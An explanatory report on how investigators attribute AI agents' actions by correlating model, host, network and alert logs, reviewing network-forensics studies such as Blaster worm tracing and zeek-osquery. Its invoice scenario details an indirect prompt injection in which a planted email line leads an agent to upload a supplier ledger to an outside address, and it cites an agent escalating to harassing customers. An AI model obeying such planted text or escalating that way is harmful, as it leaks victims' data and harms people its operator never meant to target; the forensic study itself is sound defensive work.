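# Attributing the actions of AI agents by correlating logs: what network forensics offers and where agent logs differ

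## What does it mean to attribute an agent's action?

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is responsible for something that happened on a computer system. Investigators usually do this after an intrusion, by comparing the records that machines and networks keep. AI agents complicate this work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools, so it can send messages, run commands and move files without a person approving each step. When an agent does harm, the people affected want to know whose agent it was and why it acted. Someone may have asked for the action, a stranger may have tricked the agent into it, or the agent may have taken it unprompted.

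The term "attribution" was ambiguous before AI agents existed. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes three answers to the question of who is responsible: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In one example, an office worker named Bill finds that his spreadsheet is gone, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Those records are consistent with four explanations: Susan is lying, she forgot, someone tricked her, or an intruder posed as her. An AI agent can take Susan's place in this example, and then nobody needs to press any keys.

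### How an agent works

The language model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool, such as a shell command, a web request or a database query. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

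The model often runs on its host company's computers, while the tools run on the agent's own machine or another company's service, so the traces of one action are in several places. Each new prompt contains the earlier ones, so a sentence the agent read at its third step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the prompt grew too long and the program replaced the earlier text with a summary.

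Many agents also keep memory between sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation or task with its own accumulated prompt. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which keeps daily notes and instructs the agent to read the two most recent ones when a session begins. A note the agent wrote on Monday can therefore affect what it does on Tuesday, even if nobody mentions the note in Tuesday's session. OpenClaw can also start tasks on a schedule, with no request just before them, and delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are temporary agents that work under the main agent's authority. OpenClaw's records label the main agent's instructions to a subagent as "user", so an investigator who relied on that label would wrongly attribute those instructions to a person.

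### The parties, and a case to follow

Up to six parties take part in an agent's action or are affected by it. The user makes the request. The operator, a person or organisation, deploys the agent and holds the account it runs under. The model vendor hosts the language model and logs each call to it. A tool provider runs a service that the agent reaches through a tool, such as an email system or a file store. The victim suffers the harm. Sometimes there is also an author of planted text, an outsider who has written something for the agent to find.

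One party can fill several of these roles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, says the operator and user may be a business and a member of the public, or a single developer using their own app. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) adds the role of "authority", such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, which can ask the model vendor to search its logs on a victim's behalf.

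Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent for its accounts office. The firm is the operator. It pays for the account with the model vendor, and it gave the agent tools for searching mail, opening files on the company drive and making web requests. A clerk, the user, asks the agent to summarise the month's supplier invoices. The agent searches the mailbox and opens eleven emails. One of them, apparently from a supplier, contains an instruction for any assistant that processes it to upload the supplier ledger to an outside address "for reconciliation". The agent opens the ledger, sends it to that address and then gives the clerk a good summary of the invoices. The ledger holds the suppliers' bank details, so the suppliers are victims along with the firm.

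The case is invented, but it closely resembles a documented type of attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack in which a model built into an email client forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls. NIST adds that many such attacks harm the model's own user.

### What makes an instruction an injected one

The line in the email is an injected instruction, which is text planted in content the agent reads (a web page, email or tool result) that the agent treats as a command. Greshake and colleagues named this technique indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In direct prompt injection, a user types the malicious instruction into the interface, whereas in the indirect kind the attacker never addresses the agent and leaves the text where the agent will come across it. The attack works because a language model receives instructions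 and the content it reads through the same input.

The planted line differs from a legitimate order because its writer has no authority to direct the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines an indirect injection as a case where instructions in outside content influence an agent although their source has no such authority. This authority comes from rules about who may give orders, not from the text itself. Anthropic recognises three sources of orders: itself, operators and users. Emails, documents and tool results are information, and a model should treat any instructions inside them as facts about the content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority.

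The same sentence can therefore be an order or an injection, depending on who wrote it. If the clerk had typed "upload the ledger to this address", the agent would have been following an order. The case would be less clear if the clerk had typed "read the supplier's email and follow the instructions in it", because the clerk would have given the email some authority, though hardly enough to justify uploading the ledger.

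The second condition is that the planted text affects what the agent does. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against these attacks, defines an injection by what it causes in the agent's next step, regardless of how the attacker phrased it. On this view, planted text that an agent reads and ignores is only an attempt. An investigator who finds such text in a mailbox has found a possible cause and still has to show that it influenced the agent.

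### Identification and causation

Researchers now use "attribution" for two different questions. The first is identification, which means establishing which agent session acted and under whose account. Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" in this sense, for determining which operator deployed the agent behind an observed interaction. The second is causation, which means establishing whether the action came from the operator's or user's request, an injected instruction, or the agent's own choice. Gruber and Hilgert make this question central to forensic work, distinguishing what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended".

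Finding the account behind an agent's action and finding the cause of that action are separate problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved. Chocron and colleagues give three examples of harm that no operator wanted. A customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates into harassment. A misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with requests. A browsing agent encounters an injected instruction on a web page and starts sending data out. In each case, the people affected can't observe anything that identifies the account. The causes differ, however, because the first agent elaborated a loose goal, the second had a careless operator, and the third followed an outsider's instruction.

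In the invoice scenario, the difficulty of attribution depends on who is asking. The furniture maker can quickly learn that its own agent sent the ledger, but establishing why is harder. A supplier that later discovers a fraudster has its bank details may not even know that an agent was involved.

Identification has a definite answer, even if no one can find it, but researchers have not agreed on the possible answers for causation. *AttriGuard* classifies every tool call as either "intent-supported" or "observation-driven", with no separate class for an action the agent thought up itself. Gruber and Hilgert propose a scale that runs from actions the user directly instructed, through those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, to those it initiated autonomously, with "indeterminate" for the rest. Their scale has no separate category for actions caused by planted text. Each scheme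 suits its purpose, which is deciding whether to block a call in *AttriGuard* and measuring autonomy in Gruber and Hilgert's work, but an investigator of the ledger upload needs both.

"The agent's own choice" is the loosest of the three answers. It covers actions that no instruction in the model's context, legitimate or planted, called for, and it implies nothing about consciousness or free will. The boundary between this answer and the user's request is also unclear. The retention agent was instructed to reduce cancellations, but harassment was its own interpretation of how to do that.

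### One action, several causes

The ledger would have stayed on the company drive if the email had not contained the planted line, if the clerk had not asked for the summary that gave the agent a reason to open the email, if the operator had withheld the web-request tool, or if the firm had used a model that ignores instructions in emails. The planted line, the clerk's request, the tool and the choice of model are each what lawyers call a "but-for" cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that liability requires the defendant to be a but-for cause of the injury. But too many causes pass this test, so people and courts have to select among them.

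Which one they should select depends partly on what they want explained. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) builds this into a benchmark. An AI model receives the record of an agent's run and a specific question about one of its actions. The right answer is the earliest visible step that committed the agent to the aspect of the action being asked about. In the ledger case, the question "why did a file leave the firm?" leads to the email. "Why was the agent reading that mailbox?" leads to the clerk. If the drive held three versions of the ledger and the email did not specify which to send, "why this version?" leads to the agent.

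*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives worked cases in which one cause counts as primary. In one, an instruction stored in the agent's memory is the primary cause of a later disclosure, and the tool calls in between only carry it out. In another, a series of exchanges builds up a pretext, but a later user instruction is the primary cause of the agent's access to credentials. In a third, the agent encounters an injected instruction in a tool result but still completes the user's task, so the benchmark treats the user's request as the cause and the injected text as a distractor. The third case is the most useful for an investigator because it shows that suspicious text shortly before an action is not enough to explain the action.

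### Cause and blame

Even a complete causal account would not settle who should answer for the harm. Carro and Lagnado gave participants short stories about a user, an AI system and the hacking of bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's causality and blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user higher than the AI on both causality (82 against 62) and blame (87 against 47). When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen hacking as the means, they rated the AI higher on both causality (80 against 51) and blame (74 against 50).

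Participants also estimated how likely the harm would have been without each party. In the story where the user ordered the hacking, those estimates did not differ significantly between user and AI, but the blame scores differed by forty points. So blame depended on something besides whether each party was necessary for the harm, and Carro and Lagnado think it was how freely each party acted. The participants were laypeople, a little over fifty per story, and their answers do not show how a court would rule. Carro and Lagnado argue that lay opinion and court rulings are connected, because legal judgments of causation often rest on common sense.

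Responsibility can also follow from a role. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use of its models on their platforms, whatever the cause of a particular misstep. The furniture maker may owe its suppliers an explanation for an upload it neither wanted nor foresaw. Logs can help establish what the furniture maker knew and which permissions it had granted, but not how much care it should have taken.

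### The records and who holds them

NIST's guide to computer forensics (2006) groups the sources of evidence into files, operating systems, network traffic and applications. Investigators of an attack draw on three kinds of record in particular. A machine's host logs list events on that machine, such as the programs it started, the files they opened and the accounts that logged in. Network logs list exchanges between machines, usually as network flows. A flow is one exchange between two machines, identified by two addresses, two ports and a protocol (a port is a number that directs data to the right program on a machine). The third kind is the alert from an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that watches traffic or hosts for activity that looks like an attack, either because it matches a known pattern or because it departs from what is normal.

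Engineers divide network communication into seven layers, known as the OSI model, and two of them matter for agents. The network layer moves data from one address to another. The application layer holds what the programs exchange, such as a web request or an email. Forensic Focus' *Network Forensics* explains that the lower layers provide evidence of addresses and routes, while the application layer reveals content and the user's actions. For the ledger, a lower-layer record might be that a machine in the accounts office sent four megabytes to an unfamiliar address at 10:42. The application-layer record would be a web upload of a file named "ledger". Encryption hides the application-layer record from a device that watches the traffic in transit, but leaves the lower-layer record visible.

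An agent can also produce a session transcript, which stores messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning text the model writes before it acts. The parties in the invoice scenario hold very different shares of these records.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (user) | The request and the finished summary | The upload, unless the interface displays tool calls |
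| Furniture maker (operator) | Its own host logs, network logs and IDS alerts; the transcript, if the agent kept one | Who wrote the email; where the ledger went after the outside address |
| Model vendor | The text of each prompt and reply, with the time and the account | The upload itself, as distinct from the tool result that the agent passed back |
| Email service (tool provider) | The email's arrival and its stated sender; the agent's searches of the mailbox | Why the agent searched, and what it did next |
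| Supplier (victim) | Later misuse of its bank details | The agent, the account and the email |
| Author of the planted text | The email as sent; the ledger as it arrives, and the address it came from | The clerk's request and the rest of the agent's prompt |

Only the transcript and the vendor's log show the planted line and the order to upload together. The firm's network logs may show just an ordinary connection to a new address, which would look the same if the clerk had asked for the upload.

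## How do investigators trace an attack across host, network and alert logs?

No single log covers a whole attack, so investigators have to match records from several. They usually look for values that occur in more than one log, such as an address, a port or an account name, and then check that the times agree. *Tracing Technique for Blaster Attack* (Siti Rahayu, Robiah and colleagues, 2009) is a small study that demonstrates this procedure. Blaster was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it infected at least 100,000 Windows systems in 2003. The researchers released a variant of it on a test network and traced it from a victim back to the attacker. They printed the log lines they used, so anyone can check the trace.

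### The test network and the fingerprint

The network had two VLANs (virtual local networks, which separate groups of machines even on shared equipment) joined by a router. Each VLAN held two victim machines running Windows XP, and one VLAN also held the attacker's machine. Two more servers ran an IDS and a time service, and the researchers set up clock synchronisation before launching the worm. The run lasted 30 minutes.

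Every Windows machine kept a personal firewall log, which recorded the connections the firewall allowed or refused, and the Windows security, system and application logs. The researchers list all four, along with the IDS alerts, under the application layer. At the network layer they captured packets, the units in which data crosses a network, but they used the captures only for verification and did not print them. The printed trace therefore comes entirely from logs that programs wrote, although the firewall entries include addresses and ports from the lower layers.

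A fingerprint is a known pattern of traces that an attack leaves in particular logs. The Blaster worm's fingerprint begins at TCP port 135, where Windows accepts remote procedure calls (RPCs), requests from one machine for another to run code. The worm sends a request that overflows the memory set aside for it and opens a back door on TCP port 4444. The attacking machine uses the back door to make the victim download the worm's file, msblast.exe, over UDP port 69 and run it. The attack can also crash the RPC service, after which Windows reboots. Siti Rahayu and colleagues took the pattern from descriptions by Microsoft and two antivirus companies, and searched for port 135, port 4444, and the crash and reboot, in that order.

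### From the victim back to the attacker

The table gives the main printed records in order of time. The attacker is 192.168.2.150 and the victim is 192.168.3.13.

| Time | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10:56 | IDS alerts | TCP port sweep by 192.168.2.150, target 192.168.3.1 |
| 14:11:43 | IDS alerts | TCP port sweep by 192.168.2.150, target 192.168.3.34 |
| 14:13:08 | Attacker's security log | New process 1640: Blaster.exe, on the desktop of user "aminah" |
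| 14:13:33 | Attacker's firewall log | OPEN TCP, attacker's port 3284 to victim's port 135 |
| 14:13:34 | Victim's firewall log | OPEN-INBOUND TCP, attacker's port 3284 to victim's port 135 |
| 14:13:56 | Attacker's firewall log | OPEN TCP, attacker's port 3297 to victim's port 4444 |
| 14:14:00 | Victim's application log | Fault in svchost.exe |
| 14:14:01 | Victim's firewall log | DROP TCP, attacker's port 3297 to victim's port 4444 |
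| 14:19:00 | Victim's application log | svchost.exe "generated an application error" |
| 14:19:00 | Victim's system log | RPC service "terminated unexpectedly"; reboot in 60,000 milliseconds |
| 14:20:03 | Victim's security log | "Windows is shutting down" |

The researchers first searched the victim's firewall log for an incoming TCP connection to port 135. The record at 14:13:34 contained the caller's address and its source port (the temporary number a machine picks for its end of a connection), which was 3284. They then searched the same log for a later connection between the same two addresses to port 4444, and found one at 14:14:01 from source port 3297.

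The victim's event logs contain no network addresses, so investigators can match them to the firewall records only by machine and time. At 14:19:00 the application log records an error in svchost.exe, a Windows program that runs background services. In the same second the system log records that the RPC service failed and that the machine would restart in a minute, and the shutdown follows on schedule. Although these entries don't mention port 135 or the attacker, they support the trace because Blaster is known to have this effect and because they come about five minutes after the connections.

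The researchers then checked the firewall log on the attacker's machine for the two source ports. It has matching outgoing connections, from port 3284 to port 135 and from port 3297 to port 4444. This is the strongest link in the trace, because two separate machines recorded the same addresses, ports and protocol, one second apart for port 135 and five seconds apart for port 4444. The attacker's log also has connections to port 135 on three neighbouring machines in the same second, from source ports 3283, 3285 and 3286, which looks like a program working through a list of addresses.

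The attacker's security log shows that someone logged in as "aminah" started Blaster.exe at 14:13:08, 25 seconds before the connections began. That record has no addresses or ports, and the firewall records have no process number, so the researchers had to link the two by the file's name and the timing. Finally, they searched the IDS alerts for the attacker's address and found two port sweeps, in which one machine tries the same port on many others.

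### Checking the trace against the printed logs

The link between the two firewalls is sound, but the researchers also count as confirmation two IDS alerts that the search algorithm would reject. The algorithm accepts only alerts timed between the victim's two firewall records, from 14:13:34 to 14:14:01, and both alerts came earlier and listed other targets. A fallback allows an alert to match the attacker's address but not the victim's, but it keeps the same time window, so neither alert qualifies.

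Both alerts also precede the recorded start of Blaster.exe. The IDS clock may have been slow, since the attacker's firewall log shows a connection to 192.168.3.34, one of the swept addresses, closing at 14:15:11. Alternatively, the worm may have been launched earlier. The printed records aren't enough to determine which happened.

A more serious mismatch occurs at port 4444, where the algorithm requires the action OPEN but the victim's log records DROP, meaning that the firewall refused the connection. Taken literally, the procedure stops here, because every later search depends on a value from this record. In the text, the researchers search for DROP instead and treat the result as a sign that the worm exploited the port. A dropped connection shows only an attempt to reach the back door, not the use that an open connection would have shown. The attacker's log records the same connection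 as OPEN, so an investigator who saw only that log would probably have concluded that it succeeded.

Several smaller errors would also mislead anyone who followed the paper exactly. The text gives the first source port as 3824, but both firewall logs record 3284, so a search for 3824 would find nothing. The headings of the algorithms for the victim's security and application logs are swapped. The algorithm for the attacker's security log looks for a shutdown message after the port 4444 connection, but the researchers cite the start of Blaster.exe, 48 seconds before the connection. The trace worked because people who understood the attack read the logs and allowed for such discrepancies.

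The experimenters also had the unusual advantages of knowing which worm they were looking for, because they had started it, and of being able to open the logs on the attacker's machine. The experiment shows that records from both ends of a known attack match fairly well, but it does not estimate how often the same search would implicate an innocent machine on a busy network.

### What changes with another attack

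In *Scenario Based Worm Trace Pattern Identification Technique* (2010), Siti Rahayu, Robiah and colleagues repeated the experiment for one hour with one attacker and seven victims. This time they treated traffic on UDP port 69 and the file msblast.exe as signs of a completed infection. The first attacker's attempts on two machines, Yusof and Selamat, left traces on ports 135 and 4444 but not on port 69, so the researchers concluded that the worm had opened the back door on both machines but failed to transfer its code. By that standard, the records printed in 2009 show an attack on 192.168.3.13 but no completed infection.

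In the larger run, a machine called Sahib also went from victim to attacker. It caught the worm from Tarmizi, where the researchers had launched it, and then attacked Yusof. Sahib's firewall log therefore has incoming connections to port 135, which mark it as a victim, and outgoing ones, which mark it as an attacker. An investigator who started at Yusof and stopped at the source address of the attack would have blamed Sahib. Tracing the worm back to Tarmizi requires Sahib's logs as well.

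Sasser, a worm that appeared in 2004, spreads much like Blaster but through a different flaw in Windows, so investigators need a new fingerprint to trace it. In *Advanced Trace Pattern For Computer Intrusion Discovery* (2010), Siti Rahayu, Robiah and colleagues ran Sasser in three scenarios and found traces on ports 445, 9996 and 5554, plus a further port that the worm needed for the transfer. Sasser can also crash a Windows security service and force a reboot, but those traces appeared in the victims' logs in only one scenario, so a search that required them would have missed the victims in the other two. The researchers still included the crash in their general pattern because antivirus companies had reported it.

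### From one trace to a general procedure

All these traces involve repeatedly taking a value from one record and looking for it in another. *The Kerf toolkit for intrusion analysis* (Aslam, Bratus and colleagues, 2004) describes a query language built around that step. An investigator writes a guess about the attack as a sequence of records, with a variable wherever two records must share a value. For example, one query looks for the creation of a user account followed by a login to the same account, whatever its name. Another clause limits the time between the records, for example to five minutes either way. The investigator runs the query, looks at the matches and revises the guess. Unlike the Blaster algorithm, this method doesn't require a complete fingerprint at the start, but the investigator does need a reasonable idea of what to look for.

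On a large network, an intrusion detection system raises too many alerts for anyone to follow up one by one. Alert correlation reduces them to a smaller number of reports about attacks. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) divides the work into stages and explains them with an attack that sets off seven alerts. An attacker scans a Linux machine, breaks in through its Apache web server, and then runs a different exploit twice to gain full control. During the scan, an unrelated worm tries an exploit for Microsoft's web server against the same machine.

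The correlation software first normalises the alerts by putting them in one format and giving the same attack the same name whichever sensor reported it. It also fills in missing times and addresses where it can. Next it merges duplicates. Two sensors reported the scan, and the software joins their alerts because they match on every attribute they share and fall within two seconds of each other.

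The software then checks whether each attack succeeded. The worm's attack can't have worked, because the machine doesn't run Microsoft's web server, so the software marks that alert as irrelevant. Valeur and colleagues warn that correlating failed attacks can produce attack scenarios that never took place. To verify an attack, the software can consult a stored list of machines and the programs they run, but the list may be out of date. It can instead probe the victim directly, which gives current information but may disrupt the machine. A dropped connection like the one in the Blaster study is the type of evidence used in this step.

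Several stages then link the remaining alerts. One groups repeated attacks by the same attacker on the same target, which joins the two attempts to gain full control. Another matches network alerts to host alerts, and a later one looks for multi-step patterns, including attacks that use one captured machine to reach the next. The seven alerts become one report of a three-step attack, with the worm left out.

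How much each stage contributed depended on the data. In traffic from a hacking contest, where every subnetwork had its own IDS, merging duplicates cut the number of alerts by 28%. It had no effect on two data sets from a single sensor. On another data set, the software found six multi-step attacks after filling in missing details, but none without that step. None of the data sets came with a list of correct answers, so Valeur and colleagues judged by hand whether the groupings made sense.

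### Evidence graphs and missing records

Once an attack passes through several machines, a list of matched records becomes hard to follow. Wang and Daniels, in *A Graph Based Approach Toward Network Forensics Analysis* (2008), drew the matches as an evidence graph. Their system used one set of rules to correlate alerts and another to group the results into an attack. Liu, Singhal and Wijesekera, in *A Model Towards Using Evidence From Security Events For Network Attack Analysis*, give a formal version:

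*G* = (*N*ₕ, *N*ₑ, *E*, *L*, *N*ₕ-Attr, *N*ₑ-Attr), with *E* ⊆ (*N*ₕ × *N*ₑ) ∪ (*N*ₑ × *N*ₕ)

*N*ₕ is the set of host computers and *N*ₑ is the set of pieces of evidence. *L* gives each node its label, and the last two terms hold the attributes of the hosts and the evidence. The condition on *E*, the set of edges, means that every edge joins a host to a piece of evidence. Two hosts never connect directly, so every link between machines needs a record to support it. A host can be a source, a target, a stepping stone, or "affiliated", which means that it interacted suspiciously with a host of one of the other three types. Evidence gets a relevance of 1 if it reflects a real attack that could have worked, 0 if the attack was irrelevant, and 0.5 if nobody can tell. In a graph of the second Blaster experiment, Tarmizi would be a source and Sahib a stepping stone.

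Liu and colleagues also wanted to handle gaps in the evidence, since attackers delete logs. They wrote their knowledge of attacks as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference. On their experimental network, an IDS alert recorded a suspicious type of code sent from the attacker to a workstation with a known flaw in Internet Explorer. From that alert, they used the rules to infer that the attacker could have taken over the workstation. They call this inference inductive, though in logic it is deductive. No log recorded a takeover, so the investigators examined the workstation itself and found the evidence there.

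When the forward step doesn't connect the records, the investigator reasons backwards. The investigator picks a record, proposes an attack that might have caused it, and runs the rules on that hypothesis to see whether they lead to the record. This is called abductive reasoning. Several hypotheses may pass the test, and the software displays them side by side because a defence lawyer may offer a different one. A separate database lists ways of destroying evidence, such as switching off a query log, which can help explain why an expected record is missing.

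Liu, Singhal and Wijesekera report in the abstract of *A Logic Based Network Forensics Model for Evidence Analysis* (2015) that the system reduces the time and effort needed to reach definite conclusions. However, it can only find attacks that someone has described in its rules. A hypothesis that leads to the right record is also only a possible explanation, and a different hypothesis may lead to the same record.

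### Correlation on a working network

Most of these trials used staged attacks, but *Understanding Network Forensics Analysis in an Operational Environment* (Raftopoulos and Dimitropoulos, 2013) studied real infections at ETH Zurich. For four weeks in April 2011, an intrusion detection system at the edge of the campus network monitored the traffic of 28,665 active machines and raised 37 million alerts. Correlation software grouped similar alerts that were close in time, then searched for machines with a recurring pattern of attack and compromise. An analyst investigated each of the 200 resulting incidents by hand.

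The analyst had four sources: the IDS alerts, scans of the suspect machine, five blacklists of malicious addresses, and Google searches for the remote addresses and domains it had contacted. The remote address linked an alert to a blacklist entry or a web page. For machines infected with Torpig, a data-stealing program, the alerts recorded contact with its control servers, the scans showed Windows machines running software that Torpig attacks, and the searches returned pages that described the remote hosts with words like "trojan" and "bot".

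The analyst reached a verdict on 170 of the 200 incidents but could not settle the other 30, even with all four sources. IDS alerts gave useful evidence in 85% of cases, the search engine in 54.5%, scans in about 14% and blacklists in 10.5%. The figure for IDS alerts needs care because the incidents were selected using those alerts. The analyst needed two sources to be confident in 41.5% of cases, and at least three in another 14%. One source was enough for common spyware, but not for more sophisticated programs such as Torpig.

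*Shedding Light on Log Correlation in Network Forensics Analysis* (Raftopoulos, Egli and Dimitropoulos, 2012) used the 200 incidents to train a decision tree, a model that reaches a diagnosis through a series of simple tests. It diagnosed 72% of cases correctly. Since the training data came from the analyst's work, that figure mainly measures how well the tree reproduced the analyst's judgement. Neither study shows how many infections the correlation software missed.

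These are the best numbers available here for correlation outside a laboratory, but they cover a narrower task than attribution. The analyst was trying to establish whether a machine was infected and which malicious program was responsible, not who controlled the program.

### The conditions for a reliable match

Fingerprint matching needs a fingerprint that stays the same across attacks but is specific enough to exclude ordinary activity. Raftopoulos and Dimitropoulos identified 138 IDS rules that had helped confirm infections without raising false alarms. On average, these rules checked 23.5 bytes in 2.8 packet fields, compared with 11 bytes in 1.2 fields for ordinary rules. Rule writers often keep rules general so that they still work when malware changes, but general rules also match harmless traffic. A very specific rule avoids these false matches but may stop working with the next variant.

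Records also need a shared identifier, and ordinary logs often lack one. Olegård, Axelsson and Li (2025), in *When is logging sufficient?*, point out that conventional logs contain little information about which event caused which. Suppose a web server passes a visitor's request to a second server, which then queries a database. If the database log contains a malicious query, the investigator may have only its timestamp to work out whose request led to it. Olegård and colleagues propose giving every event a unique number and sending it with each message, so that the receiving program can log it as the predecessor of its own event. The investigator can then follow the numbers from the query back to the visitor's address. This requires programs to cooperate, and most protocols have no place to put such a number. The prototype required changes to the web server as well as monitoring code in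 the operating system.

Investigators who match records by time need synchronised clocks. Valeur and colleagues observed no errors from bad timestamps, and credit this mainly to synchronised clocks. They chose their two-second window by trying it and checking the results, since a shorter window misses related alerts and a longer one joins unrelated ones. In the Blaster records, a two-second window would match the two firewalls' records for port 135, which are one second apart, but miss the pair for port 4444, which are five seconds apart. Numbering events, as Olegård and colleagues propose, would remove this dependence on clocks.

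Finally, the investigator needs trustworthy records from both the victim's and the attacker's machines. Aslam and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls a machine can edit its logs, and they recommend sending each entry to a separate, protected computer as soon as the machine writes it. This preserves the victim's logs up to the break-in, but doesn't protect records on a machine that belongs to someone else. In the Blaster study, the researchers got an address and two source ports from the victim's logs, and the names of the program and the account that had started it from the attacker's machine.

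## How reliably can network traffic be tied to a program and a user?

The Blaster researchers had to infer which program had made the worm's connections, but the operating system has this information. A program uses the network through a socket, its end of a connection, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps track of which process, or running program, opened each socket. The kernel identifies each process by a number. With these records, investigators can match a flow to a process using the flow's addresses and ports instead of inferring the match from timing.

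### Matching flows to sockets

*zeek-osquery* (Haas, Sommer and Fischer, 2020) automates this match by combining two open-source tools. Zeek watches network traffic and records each flow. osquery runs on individual machines and reports their processes, sockets and users. The combined system looks for a socket with the same two addresses, two ports and protocol as the flow. On the receiving machine, it first swaps the two ends, because a socket record lists a local and a remote end, while a flow record lists the machine that opened the connection and the one that received it.

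osquery can learn about sockets in two ways, and both have gaps. It can record system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel. This method catches every new connection, but the call that opens a connection contains only the remote address and port. Alternatively, osquery can take regular snapshots of the kernel's list of sockets. A snapshot has all five values but misses any socket that opens and closes before the next one. Haas and colleagues used both methods on Linux, and snapshots alone on Windows and Mac.

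A missing local port can make the match ambiguous. Suppose a browser and an update program on one machine both connect to port 443 at the same remote address. Zeek records two flows with different local ports, but the system-call records show only two sockets with the same destination. Either socket could belong to either flow, so the system lists both programs as candidates. Two machines that contact the same destination don't cause this problem, because the system first identifies the machine by its local address.

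### Three days on an office network

Haas and colleagues tested the system for three working days on eleven Linux office machines in a university computer science department. They routed the machines' traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, so that Zeek could observe all of it at one point. Zeek recorded 344,366 flows.

The system found at least one responsible process for 86.61% of the flows. The rate was 96.05% for TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data, and 50.43% for UDP, which sends data without one. Zeek alone has to recognise programs from clues in the packets, such as the name a browser sends to websites, and it identified the program for only 212 flows, or 0.06%.

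Some matches had more than one candidate. The system narrowed 88.53% of the attributed flows to a single process, or about 77% of all flows. It found a single user for 98.14% of the attributed flows, but this was an easy test because only one person was logged in on each machine and the only other candidates were system accounts. Haas and colleagues also don't report how often the system matched a flow to the wrong program.

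Most of the UDP failures involved DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. DNS lookups made up 89% of the UDP flows. The system detected UDP sockets only through snapshots, and a lookup often ends before the next one. DNS also caused many of the ambiguous matches, because most programs on a machine send their lookups to the same server and port. Excluding DNS flows raised the share of matches with a single process from 88.53% to 93.15%.

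The other failures had a variety of causes:

- The system matched flows as they happened, and for some short flows the host's report arrived too late.
- Skype wrote ordinary IPv4 addresses in the longer IPv6 format, so the host and network records of one flow had different addresses.
- When a machine left the VPN, another machine sometimes received its address while remote servers were still sending packets to the first. No process on the new machine matched those packets.
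- Machines reuse process and socket numbers, sometimes quickly enough for two programs to fit the same record.
- A Linux process can replace its program with another and keep its number. If a flow begins at about that moment, both programs are candidates. Programs known never to use the network directly were candidates for 0.18% of the attributed flows.

Newer tools can record what happens between snapshots by using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes hooks that record the addresses, ports, process number and a nanosecond timestamp each time a program opens or accepts a TCP connection. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares several ways of collecting kernel events and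 finds that only eBPF fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. DNS lookups over UDP would need separate hooks, and on a busy machine the monitoring competes with other programs for processor time.

### Traffic from inside a virtual machine

Some of the office machines ran Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on the real one. osquery ran only on the Linux side, so the system attributed all the Windows traffic, 2.29% of flows, to the virtualisation program. This is correct, since that program opened the sockets, but it doesn't show an investigator whether a browser or malware inside Windows sent the data. Zeek identified the Windows program from clues in the packets for only 0.01% of flows.

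Better kernel hooks on the Linux side would not have helped. An AI agent's runtime, the ordinary program that queries the model and carries out its tool calls, can hide those calls just as the virtualisation program hid the Windows applications. Suppose the furniture maker's runtime has a built-in tool for web requests. The runtime owns the socket whether the agent is looking up an exchange rate for the clerk or uploading the supplier ledger. In both cases, the traffic is matched to the runtime and the account it runs under, which may be a service account that belongs to no particular person. If five clerks share the agent, all their requests may come from one process and one account.

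Shell commands are easier to trace because the runtime normally starts each one as a separate process with its own ID. The process record still doesn't show what led the model to issue the command. In an evaluation like that of Haas and colleagues, each of these flows would count as a success, so the attribution rate could be high even if an investigator had learned little about the agent. Running osquery inside Windows would have solved the problem for the virtual machines. The equivalent for an agent is for the runtime to record each tool call.

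### Shared addresses and inaccurate clocks

Haas and colleagues knew which machine held which address, but an outside investigator may have only an address from a server log. Suppose the police obtain the server that received the ledger, and its log shows a connection at 10:42 from the furniture maker's public address, port 61234. Most office networks use network address translation (NAT), in which a router replaces each machine's internal address with a shared public one. According to the guide *Network Log Forensics*, hundreds of machines may share one public address, and only the public port and the time together identify which machine made a connection. The police would need the firm's translation log, which might not include this connection because some firewalls by default log only the connections they refuse.

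The translation log gives an internal address, which may also be temporary because many networks assign addresses through a service called DHCP, sometimes for only a few hours. The DHCP log records which hardware address held the internal address at a given time. However, most modern phones randomise their hardware addresses, and the machine itself supplies the name recorded in the log. Even a correct match identifies only a device. Investigators need login records to link the device to a user, and an intruder with a stolen password produces valid login records in the victim's name.

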